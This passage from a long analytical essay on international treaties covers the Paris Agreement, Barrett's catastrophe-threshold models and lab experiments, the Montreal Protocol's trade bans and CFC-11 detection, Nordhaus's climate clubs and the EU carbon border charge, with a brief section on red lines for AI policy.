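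The pledges are shallow, as we would expect from the theory. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even if countries fully carried them out, global emissions would fall by only 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. To bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 with the smallest overshoot still possible, emissions would have to fall by 45 percent. The G20 countries, which produce 77 percent of emissions, were not on track as a group to meet even their weaker 2030 targets, according to UNEP (2025).

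A shallow agreement can still be useful. Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year from 2016. Some of that slowdown may be due to the Paris Agreement, but cheaper solar and wind power would have caused some of it anyway.

### The American withdrawals

Leaving the Paris Agreement is easy. Under Article 28, a country can give notice once it has been a member for three years, and its membership ends a year later. The first Trump administration gave notice in November 2019, and the United States left a year later, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. Biden rejoined in February 2021 and, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, committed the country to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 50 to 52 percent. Trump gave notice again on returning to office, and the second withdrawal took effect in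 January 2026. The United States is the only country to have left the agreement, and it has done so twice (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*).

According to the United Nations, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change has the same terms for leaving. But the American withdrawal from it, due in February 2027, may be harder to reverse. A country must belong to the convention before it can join the Paris Agreement, and legal experts consulted by Carbon Brief disagree about whether a future president would need a new two-thirds Senate vote to rejoin the convention. If no new vote is needed, the United States could rejoin the convention 90 days after applying and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that.

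Borenstein reported that all of the world's 20 largest economies except the United States either cut their emissions in 2025 or slowed their emissions growth. Sadasivam's (2025) review of the year for the news site Grist, *2025*, described the rest of the world, led by China, racing to build renewable energy. The United States had usually paid about 22 percent of the convention secretariat's core budget, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the shortfall.

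Other countries' commitments look weaker when examined in detail. Argentina stayed in the Paris Agreement, but in November 2026, two years late, it filed a new target that loosened its limit on emissions (Avramow, *Falta de ambición*, 2026). At the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, that month, the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected a proposed pact that lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels. About 80 countries did sign a separate target for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy used by the world's consumers by 2035 (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

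Before the talks, experts disagreed about how the American absence would affect them. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expected better results without the Trump administration. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, warned that agreement might become harder because the United States had often acted as a broker. The failure in Antalya fits Biniaz's view better, although it was only one meeting and the remaining countries had many disagreements of their own.

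The treaty's survival after a major member left is consistent with Barrett's model, in which the remaining members do a little less but do not all leave too. When one of ten members leaves, each of the others reduces its effort by a tenth. In a treaty of 196 equal members, the reduction would be about half a percent, too small to detect. The United States is much larger than the average member, so its departure should have a larger effect. Johan Rockström, a climate scientist in Germany, thinks other countries do less when the United States does little. There is no good way yet to measure this effect, because nobody knows what Argentina or any other country would have pledged if the United States had stayed.

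The Paris Agreement's survival is also weak evidence that governments are willing to make sacrifices, because a government can stay in and choose a target it would have met anyway. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at the University of Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that an American exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat, but that the world is now well on its way to a low-carbon economy. If Depledge is right, many countries are cutting emissions because clean energy has become a good investment. That helps the climate, but it does not show whether they would stay in a treaty that required them to pay for other countries' protection.

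The withdrawals also exposed a gap in Barrett's model, in which outsiders benefit from the members' work but don't interfere with it. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that supported an International Maritime Organization plan to cut emissions from shipping. The organization then failed to reach a consensus and delayed the plan. A powerful holdout can do more damage this way than by free-riding, because it makes cooperation harder for everyone else.

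## When fear of a catastrophe makes states cooperate

In Barrett's 1994 model, a country that leaves a treaty makes the shared danger a little worse and saves a lot of money. But if crossing a threshold would cause a catastrophe, and the members are only just staying below it, one departure can trigger a catastrophe that harms every country, including the one that left.

### How a threshold changes the game

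In the two-country dilemma, controlling the danger cost a country 3 and brought each country a benefit of 2. Now suppose both countries also lose 5 in a catastrophe unless both control the danger.

| | B controls the danger | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A controls the danger** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −6, B gets −3 |
| **A does not** | A gets −3, B gets −6 | A gets −5, B gets −5 |

Free-riding used to give A a payoff of 2 instead of 1, but now it gives −3. So if B acts, A will act too. If B does nothing, A can't prevent the catastrophe alone and may as well save its money. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. For this to happen, the catastrophe only has to lower each country's payoff by more than 1, which is what the country used to gain by free-riding.

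Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, extends this to any number of countries. The setting is the earlier ten-country example, with a benefit of w = 10 per unit of effort and c = 0.25 setting the cost. But now each country also loses X if total effort falls short of a threshold T. If the other countries all do their equal shares, T/N, the last one will do its share too as long as

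X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − w/c)².

The right-hand side is what it costs a country, after counting its own benefit, to raise its effort from the level it would choose alone to its full share. For the group as a whole, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile on a weaker condition:

X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − Nw/c)².

Suppose T is 5,000, so each country's share is 500. If the catastrophe would cost each country less than 1,250, the ten countries are better off letting it happen. If it would cost each more than 26,450, they are in a coordination game. Between those figures, the catastrophe is worth avoiding, but each country would save more by abandoning its share than it would lose, even if all the others were doing theirs. Barrett finds that treaties seldom succeed in that middle range.

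If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 30,000, each country gets 18,750 when all ten do their shares. A country that cut its effort to 40 would get only 15,200, so none does. A treaty without a threshold could keep only three of these countries as members, but this one keeps all ten without penalties because, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. The treaty only has to set each country's share and give governments reason to expect that the others will do theirs.

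### When the others cover for a holdout

That result assumes that the other countries won't make up for a missing one, but they may if the catastrophe is bad enough. Suppose the loss is 40,000 and one country announces that it will never raise its effort above 40. The other nine can still reach the threshold if each raises its effort from 500 to about 551, and each would rather do so than let the catastrophe happen. The holdout then gets 49,800, while the other nine get about 12,000 each. So the threat of a very bad catastrophe can make free-riding attractive again for a country that can commit first.

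Barrett answers that treaty members can commit themselves too. If a country leaves, the treaty requires the others to reduce their effort slightly, to about 488 each. The country that left must then supply about 605 to prevent the catastrophe. It will do so, because the catastrophe would be worse, but it ends up with about 4,200 instead of the 18,750 it had as a member.

This works only if the country that left believes that nine governments would knowingly leave the world short of the threshold. Barrett defends this assumption by arguing that treaties bind their members. But a legislature's refusal to act in a large state may well be more believable than a threat by a group of states to let a disaster happen to themselves.

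### Two kinds of uncertainty

Governments rarely know how much damage a catastrophe would do, but in Barrett's model this hardly matters. If the loss is equally likely to be 20,000 or 40,000, a country that goes by the average will act as if it were 30,000 and do its share. However, the model assumes that every country expects the same average. A government convinced that the loss would be only 20,000 would stop at 40, even if it knew exactly where the threshold was.

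Uncertainty about the location of the threshold does much more harm. Suppose each country would lose 30,000 in a catastrophe, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4,500 and 5,500. To be safe, each country would have to make an effort of 550. A country that does one unit less saves about 127 after allowing for the lost benefit. The chance of catastrophe rises by a tenth of a percentage point, which adds only 30 to that country's expected loss. It therefore keeps reducing its effort, and the others do the same, until each is at 40 and the catastrophe is certain.

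That first missing unit leaves the group worse off, because the added risk raises the ten countries' combined expected loss by 300. Each country would keep its effort at 550 out of self-interest only if it stood to lose at least 127,500 from the catastrophe, more than four times the loss assumed in the example. Barrett concludes that, compared with a known threshold, an uncertain one can make countries want to do more together but actually do less.

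### Students and climate accounts

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that modeled this problem as a game. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to one another. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it. Each student would go home with €20 if all six gave €2 every round, but could expect an average of €4 if nobody gave anything. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

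Some groups missed the target by only a few euros, according to IPS News. It reported that seeing one greedy player seemed to make others stop giving, and that contributions rose sharply again when the target was in danger. Milinski called the study "the most frustrating experiment I've ever done".

Barrett attributes the failures to the players' inability to communicate. Governments can negotiate, and later experiments suggest that talking helps a great deal. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version in which the computer made three players give as much as possible in the first three rounds and three give nothing. When players could announce what they meant to give, the richer ones often offered to make up the difference, and far more groups succeeded. In another version with the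 €120 target and non-binding pledges, every group succeeded.

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then tested the effect of uncertainty in an experiment published in 2012. Each player in a group of ten could buy poker chips representing "abatement", up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Ten groups played each of four treatments. In one, players knew both the threshold and the loss; in the other three, the loss, the threshold or both were uncertain.

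As the model predicts, uncertainty about the loss had little effect, but it mattered a great deal when groups were unsure of the threshold, which could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, only four reduced the chance of catastrophe at all, and the best of them got it down to 80 percent, according to Barrett's lecture slides, *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*.

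### How much uncertainty cooperation survives

In the poker-chip game, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Players therefore have a selfish reason to keep buying up to the top of the range only if €15/R is at least €0.95, so the range can be no more than 15.8 chips wide.

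Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They used five ranges, all centred on 150 chips, and assigned ten groups of ten students to each. Players first made non-binding proposals for a target and non-binding pledges of a contribution, then chose how much to give.

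| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the 140–160 treatment, where uncertainty was only slightly greater, every group suffered catastrophe. Promises lost their value at about the same level of uncertainty. Players facing less uncertainty than this had a reason to keep their promises, and to believe others would keep theirs, that players facing more uncertainty lacked.

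In these experiments the uncertainty stayed the same throughout, but scientists might learn more about a real threshold as the world approaches it. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, and researchers hope to use this slowing as an early warning.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of such a warning. They had 240 people from an Australian university play Milinski's ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and two chances to make proposals and pledges. In one treatment, the players knew that the threshold was $120. In the other three, they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, players in two of those three treatments received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range, to $84–$156 in one treatment and $108–$132 in the other.

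The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent with a known threshold and 42 percent with an uncertain one. The wide warning did not help (38 percent). The chance was 61 percent with the narrow warning, but with ten groups per treatment the improvement was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may be luck, because the groups that got the narrow warning had given a little more than the other groups with an uncertain threshold even before it came. They gave significantly more in the second half of the game.

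Even with a narrow warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. If each player had given $22 in total instead of $20, the group would have been completely safe, but only two groups in ten gave that much.

The uncertain groups gave about $101 on average, far more than the roughly $11 predicted for selfish players. They also did better than Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with the widest range, perhaps partly because the rules differed. Their threshold could be anywhere above zero, so every dollar given made catastrophe less likely. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the threshold could not be below 100 chips, so a group that gave 90 was no safer than one that gave nothing. A very uncertain threshold is therefore less damaging if a modest effort might be enough.

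### From students to governments

A government that could lose a coastline has far more at stake than a student who could lose €15, and this could make cooperation easier. In the poker-chip game, the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can withstand depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of acting, so doubling the loss would double that amount. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how precisely scientists must locate a real threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest somewhere between 10 and 30 percent of its value, though they say that neither study can answer the question directly.

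Other differences make the real problem harder. The players had equal means in most of these games, faced the same loss and had at most nine partners. Milinski told IPS News that cooperation declines as groups get larger and that many people do not know the full extent of the climate problem. The players also felt the consequences of their mistakes within the hour, whereas most of the people who would suffer from a climate catastrophe are too young to vote or not yet born.

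Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, model that delay. Each generation decides how much to emit, and all countries face catastrophe at the same known level of carbon in the air. The generation that reaches the brink stops there, even without a treaty, because it would bear the catastrophe itself. Earlier generations cut emissions too little, so later ones must consume much less to avoid catastrophe. A treaty can slow the approach to the brink, but its signatories cannot bargain with people who have not been born. Governments that care about their descendants may also have less reason to limit their own emissions today if they expect all countries to share the burden at the brink.

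The model's results are even less encouraging when countries have different thresholds. A low-lying island may become uninhabitable at a level of warming that a large northern country can survive. Other countries will then save the island only if its collapse would harm them enough, for example by sending them refugees. Even small differences between thresholds can lead to the loss of the most vulnerable countries, and a treaty may not save them all. So the threshold must be both known and the same for the states whose effort the world needs.

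### Which dangers have a visible threshold?

The millennium bug was the clearest case of a known threshold. Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that at midnight on 31 December 1999 the machines would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Everyone knew when the bug would strike, though not how much damage it would do. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong.

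Barrett uses the Y2K bug as an example of a known threshold with an uncertain loss, and adds that we will never know whether the repairs worked or the fears were exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin leans strongly towards the second view, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2017) that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The case is a weak test of cooperation because each country mainly protected itself by repairing its own computers, and could not leave the job to its neighbours.

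In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) discusses the bug alongside climate change, drug resistance and nuclear arms control, and judges that nobody has yet proposed a politically acceptable way to limit climate change rather than slow it. Barrett's 2013 paper adds other dangers that probably have thresholds. Satellite debris could become so dense that each collision sets off more, and a fish stock can fall too low to recover. But knowing that a threshold exists does little to help states cooperate if nobody knows where it is.

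Climate negotiators have tried to supply the missing number. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, but Hurlstone and colleagues point out that no such scientific view exists. *Negotiating to Avoid “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett 2014) lists about a dozen attempts by scientists to define dangerous change. Some use temperature and others use the concentration of carbon dioxide, for which the proposed limits include 350 and 450 parts per million. The climate also has several thresholds. A 2008 study put the loss of the Greenland ice sheet at 1 to 2°C of further warming and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest at 3 to 4°C, and scientists have since revised such ranges.

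For the large polar ice sheets together, one influential estimate places the threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million. Barrett and Dannenberg apply their model to this range and conclude that states would do best to stay at 350, which the world has already passed, but may behave in a way that takes them beyond 550. Early warnings might narrow the range, but they can miss a real threshold or signal one that isn't there, and they tend to leave little time to act.

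### Red lines for AI

Nobody has found a level of computing power or ability at which an AI system becomes impossible to control. Experts disagree about whether a single threshold exists, and crossing it would not be a safe way to find out. In Barrett's terms, both the threshold and the loss are very uncertain, so fear alone is unlikely to sustain an agreement unless governments come to believe the loss would be enormous.

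Lawmakers and companies have set their own thresholds for AI risk. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model just above that figure is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, and the European Commission can change the number. Several developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These measure danger more directly because they concern what a model can do, but a developer may not discover that a model has crossed one until after training it.

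A red line usually means an outright prohibition. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples include prohibitions on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Some of these acts would be dangerous in themselves, but all the lines would be set by agreement, without anyone knowing that catastrophe begins exactly there.

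A convention can still help states coordinate, because governments know what the others expect and can recognise a breach more easily. Intermediate goals seem to have a similar effect in the laboratory. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a ten-round game in which groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target if they also had to reach one by the halfway point. But crossing an agreed line does not automatically bring a state the loss it would suffer from crossing a real threshold that everyone could see. The 2°C limit has had this weakness since Copenhagen.

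Barrett jokes that states could solve the problem by building a doomsday machine that would trigger a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a certain level. The economist Thomas Schelling told Barrett about a similar idea from the early nuclear age. Some people had speculated that the atmosphere might ignite after a certain number of nuclear explosions. If anyone could establish that number, Schelling thought, it would be a great idea to set off almost that many bombs, because then nobody would dare to use another.

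The US Congress tried a milder version of this when it scheduled automatic tax rises and spending cuts for the end of 2012, known as the fiscal cliff, to force itself to reach a budget deal. Barrett notes that the threat was weak because the economy would not have gone into recession immediately. When the deadline came, Congress also postponed the spending cuts by two months. States can move a red line for AI in the same way.

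A red line therefore needs a penalty that other states will actually impose. In the poker-chip game, a player saved at most €0.95 by withholding an expensive chip. A guaranteed fine of €1 for each chip missing from a player's fair share would have exceeded that saving, so players would have gained by buying enough chips for complete safety, even in the treatments where every group failed. They would not have needed to know where the threshold was.

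## What it takes for a rule to leave nowhere to go

Governments can keep firms from escaping a rule by getting every jurisdiction to adopt it, or by making firms that move lose so much business that moving isn't worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, agreed in 1987, initially threatened the trade of countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

### Five conditions

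A worldwide rule leaves no way out if:

- it covers every jurisdiction able to host the activity;
- the authorities in each one enforce it, and have not merely signed it;
- somebody detects violations in time to prevent the harm;
- outsiders cannot get the inputs they need, or cannot sell what they make;
- staying out costs a state more than joining.

Few rules meet all five conditions, but some conditions can make up for others. Control of inputs can replace coverage. If only member states make a machine that the activity requires, and they refuse to sell it to outsiders, outsiders cannot host the activity. Restricting access to markets can also replace coverage if the activity depends on customers in member states. Port inspection plays a similar role for ships. Market restrictions would stop a factory that exports refrigerators, but they would have little effect on a government that wants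 a weapon for its own use.

Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. If a firm gains 10 from a violation, a fine of 40 deters it when the chance of being caught is above 25 percent, and a fine of 100 deters it when the chance is above 10 percent. But no fine deters a firm that has no chance of being caught. And where a single violation could cause a catastrophe, a fine afterward doesn't help the victims, so inspectors have to detect preparations for a violation before it happens.

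Members can use payments, penalties or both to win over a reluctant state. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that an effective trade sanction never has to be used. A successful threat is therefore free, whereas a payment costs the members money even when it works.

### The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are not hard to make, so if the industrial countries had simply stopped production, factories elsewhere could have supplied the same customers.

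The negotiators therefore wrote a ban on trade with non-members into Article 4 of the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* reproduces the original wording, which gave members one year from the treaty's start to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing-country members could not export them to non-members either. The current version, as amended, applies the export ban to every member. Members are also to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, loans or insurance for exporting equipment that would help a non-member produce them.

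Members also agreed to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those from non-members. They were to consider also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. That ban would have addressed the kind of problem posed by the asbestos yarn from Agua Prieta, which buyers could not tell from American yarn. According to Barrett, members never imposed it and did not need to.

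Two further provisions in Article 4 made the ban more precise. A non-member that could show it was complying fully with the controls could go on trading, so the ban applied only to non-members that failed to control the chemicals. A member that had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counted as a non-member for that chemical, so joining in 1987 did not by itself protect a state's trade in substances added later.

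Governments often hesitate to impose sanctions because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. Barrett argues that leakage, which usually weakens a partial rule, made the threat to ban imports from non-members credible. If CFC production moved to a non-member, a member that had closed its own factories would lose much of the benefit, and its remaining manufacturers would lose sales. Banning the imports was therefore in its own interest.

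### Substitutes, payments and the last members

The trade ban made staying out more expensive, and countries could join at lower cost because cheaper substitutes were available. Makers of spray cans could switch to hydrocarbon gases, and many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Refrigeration was harder, but chemical companies soon had replacements to sell, and a worldwide ban on the old product would create a market for them.

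Developing countries still had reason to refuse to join. They had used few CFCs and expected to need many more refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the costs that the rules impose on poorer ones. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such a fund.

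Barrett is sceptical about how much payments can achieve by themselves. He thinks they mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere, and rich countries can free-ride on payments too. He sees a different role for payments, which is to help make sanctions fair. A trade ban against a country that cannot afford to comply looks like bullying, but it looks more reasonable when the members have offered to pay.

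The treaty also ensured that the first countries to join wouldn't have to act alone, because it could take effect only when at least 11 states, with at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. By then a non-member would already be cut off from much of the market. Later research by the economist Ulrich Wagner, cited in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade ban.

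Timor-Leste announced on 16 September 2009 that it had ratified the Montreal Protocol. This brought the total to 196 parties and made the protocol the first environmental agreement with universal membership, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009). UNEP (2014) counted 197. But the parties had not all accepted the same obligations. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/1*, 193 had ratified the first major amendment as of October 2009, and only 160 had ratified the most recent one at the time.

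Barrett reports that the same trade threat worked on a member that was about to break the rules. In the 1990s Russia warned that it would miss its deadline for ending CFC production, and the other members threatened, more implicitly than explicitly, to restrict its trade. Barrett concludes more generally that a penalty strong enough to keep a state from leaving will also keep it from cheating, because a state can gain no more by cheating than by leaving. The argument assumes that the other members find out about the cheating.

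The combination of the members' self-interest, the sanctions, the payments and the cheap substitutes worked. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed, because they can't be tested separately.

Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce those too. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Funding is weaker. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported an expert panel's estimate that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from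 earlier years. The secretariat calls the support adequate, but it is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure.

### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, in every country. Old foam and refrigerators would go on leaking it for decades, but emissions should have fallen steadily. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, which probably meant that someone was making CFC-11 again.

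Monitoring stations far from any factory can show that the world total has risen, but not where the gas comes from. Two stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, were close enough to help locate the source. Their frequent readings jump when the wind carries polluted air past. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the researchers used weather data in computer models to simulate how plumes travel through the atmosphere. They then compared the simulations with the readings to estimate how much gas each region had released.

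*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* reported that emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but too few monitoring stations were in the right places to tell. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

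Emissions then fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was releasing about 5,000 tonnes a year, some 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–2017 and below the level before the rise. Two related chemicals, one of them an ingredient of CFC-11, had begun to decline a year or two earlier, which suggests production fell during 2017 and 2018. China's government acted against illegal producers after the reports, but some of the fall may have come before the publicity. The episode probably did not delay the ozone layer's recovery by much, but foam and equipment in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and much of that could still escape.

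Every country had joined the treaty, so none was a legal haven, but the firms found a place to evade the rule inside a member state. The trade ban did little to help because the makers and users of the gas could be in the same province. The treaty lacked enforcement on the ground and early detection, and the first report came five years after the rise began.

The detection that did happen was possible because CFC-11 drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure it without Beijing's permission or access to any factory. Experiments with a dangerous virus leave nothing to measure from abroad unless something goes wrong. A rule against them would therefore need inspectors, while the ozone treaty could rely partly on air measurements from neighboring countries.

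Even for ozone, the treaty's members have been slow to fill gaps in monitoring. At their November 2026 meeting they discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured level in the air does not match what countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in regions that lack them, or on further measures against illegal trade. The treaty already requires licences to import and export ozone-depleting substances, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains, but smugglers evade this requirement.

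### Nordhaus's climate club

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban covered a few chemicals and the products that contained them. Producing almost anything in a modern economy emits some greenhouse gases, so a similar ban for climate change would cover almost all trade. Barrett wrote in 2000 that governments would find it virtually impossible to work out the emissions from producing each traded good.

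The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way around this in a 2015 paper, *Climate Clubs*. Countries in the club would each set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff is a penalty for staying out, it need not depend on a product's emissions, so customs officers would not have to calculate them.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club that required more than minimal emissions cuts was stable. With a carbon price of $25 per tonne, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left many regions outside.

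The tariff works less well at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price, much as costs rose faster than effort in the ten-country treaty model. The harm from a tariff does not rise with the club's ambition, so a tariff large enough to secure a mild agreement can be too small to secure a demanding one.

The model also assumes that countries outside the club do not respond with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus supposed that all countries would first agree to ban such retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg find this promise hard to believe, because fear of retaliation is much of what keeps countries from imposing tariffs.

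### What happens when outsiders hit back

Barrett and Dannenberg worked out how many countries a club needs if outsiders do retaliate. Suppose there are N equal countries, and k of the others have joined. A country that joins trades freely with those k and has a tariff war with the rest. A country that stays out trades freely with the other N − 1 − k outsiders and has a tariff war with the members. Let g be the gain from free trade with one partner instead of a tariff war, and f the amount a country saves by free-riding. Joining pays when

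g × [k − (N − 1 − k)] > f,

which means that

k > (N − 1)/2 + f/(2g).

So a country gains by joining only if more than half of the others have already joined, however valuable trade is. If exactly half have joined, it would lose as many trading partners by joining as by staying out, and joining would also require it to contribute its share of the public good. The first countries to form a club are therefore worse off unless others follow. If g is too small, the last country would not gain by joining even if all the others had.

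In the experiment, students in Germany played in groups of five with red and black cards, and handing in a red card meant cooperating. The instructions did not mention trade or climate. The table gives each player's payoff once a group had linked trade to cooperation.

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small gains from trade:** cooperate | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
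| **Small gains from trade:** refuse | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| **Large gains from trade:** cooperate | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| **Large gains from trade:** refuse | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

When the gains from trade are small, a player does better by cooperating only if all four others cooperate, but three others are enough when the gains are large.

A threat that persuades only some players can leave the group worse off than no threat at all. Suppose two players cooperate and three refuse in the game with small gains. The two get 5 each and the three get 11 each, for a total of 43. Without the link, the players would have earned a total of 55 from the same choices, because they would all have kept trading freely.

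Each group first played five rounds without the link, then voted four times on whether to have it, playing five more rounds after each vote. Under one set of rules, a single player could impose the link on everybody, much as one country can start a tariff war. With large gains from trade, 19 of the 20 groups tried the link, and 15 of those cooperated successfully. With small gains, all 20 groups tried it, and coordination failed about half the time. In 15 of 18 cases of failure, the group either kept the link and went on failing or gave it up.

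Under the other rules, the link took effect only if enough of the five players voted for it: three when gains from trade were large, or four when they were small. Those who had voted for it then had to cooperate. This threshold resembles the minimum number of ratifications in the Montreal Protocol. Groups were slower to try the link under these rules. With small gains, only 40 percent of groups adopted it at the first vote, but 75 percent had it after the last vote, and by then every player in the groups with the link was cooperating. Average earnings in that final stage were about 13 a round, compared with just under 12 when one player could impose the link.

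Barrett and Dannenberg also tried majority voting without the duty to cooperate, and it did no better than letting one player decide. The improvement seems to have come from the duty, because members could be sure before taking any risk themselves that enough others would act.

The students were equals, but countries are not, and a very large economy could do more than an ordinary member to push a club past its tipping point or keep it from getting there. The United States has already shown how a large economy might hold a club back, by threatening tariffs against supporters of the plan to cut shipping emissions. The experiment also assumed that groups without a link would trade freely. If countries are already fighting over tariffs, a club puts less beneficial trade at risk, but it also has less to threaten outsiders with.

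### The European border charge

The closest real example of a climate club is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Factories in the EU have to hold permits for their carbon emissions, and the mechanism makes importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity pay a matching price. If the exporter has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it.

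Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU carbon price is €80. When the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the producing country already charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes only €100, and the other €60 goes to that country's government. Countries that export steel to Europe therefore have a reason to introduce their own carbon price and keep the money, much as the global minimum tax gives tax havens a reason to tax profits themselves.

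Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and have owed money on goods brought in since 1 January 2026. They will start buying certificates for those goods in February 2027. The charge is still small because European factories get many permits free and importers receive a matching allowance. The free permits and the allowance are due to end by 2034. The EU has also exempted importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes a year of most of these goods. This exempts most importers, who together account for hardly any of the emissions.

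The charge is much milder than Nordhaus's tariff. It falls only on a few goods and only on the carbon emitted in making them, so a country that exports none of them to Europe can ignore it. It removes much of a steelmaker's reason to leave Germany if its customers are there, but not if they are in Asia. A foreign producer can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its emissions. A manufacturer can avoid the charge by turning the steel into a washing machine before exporting it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

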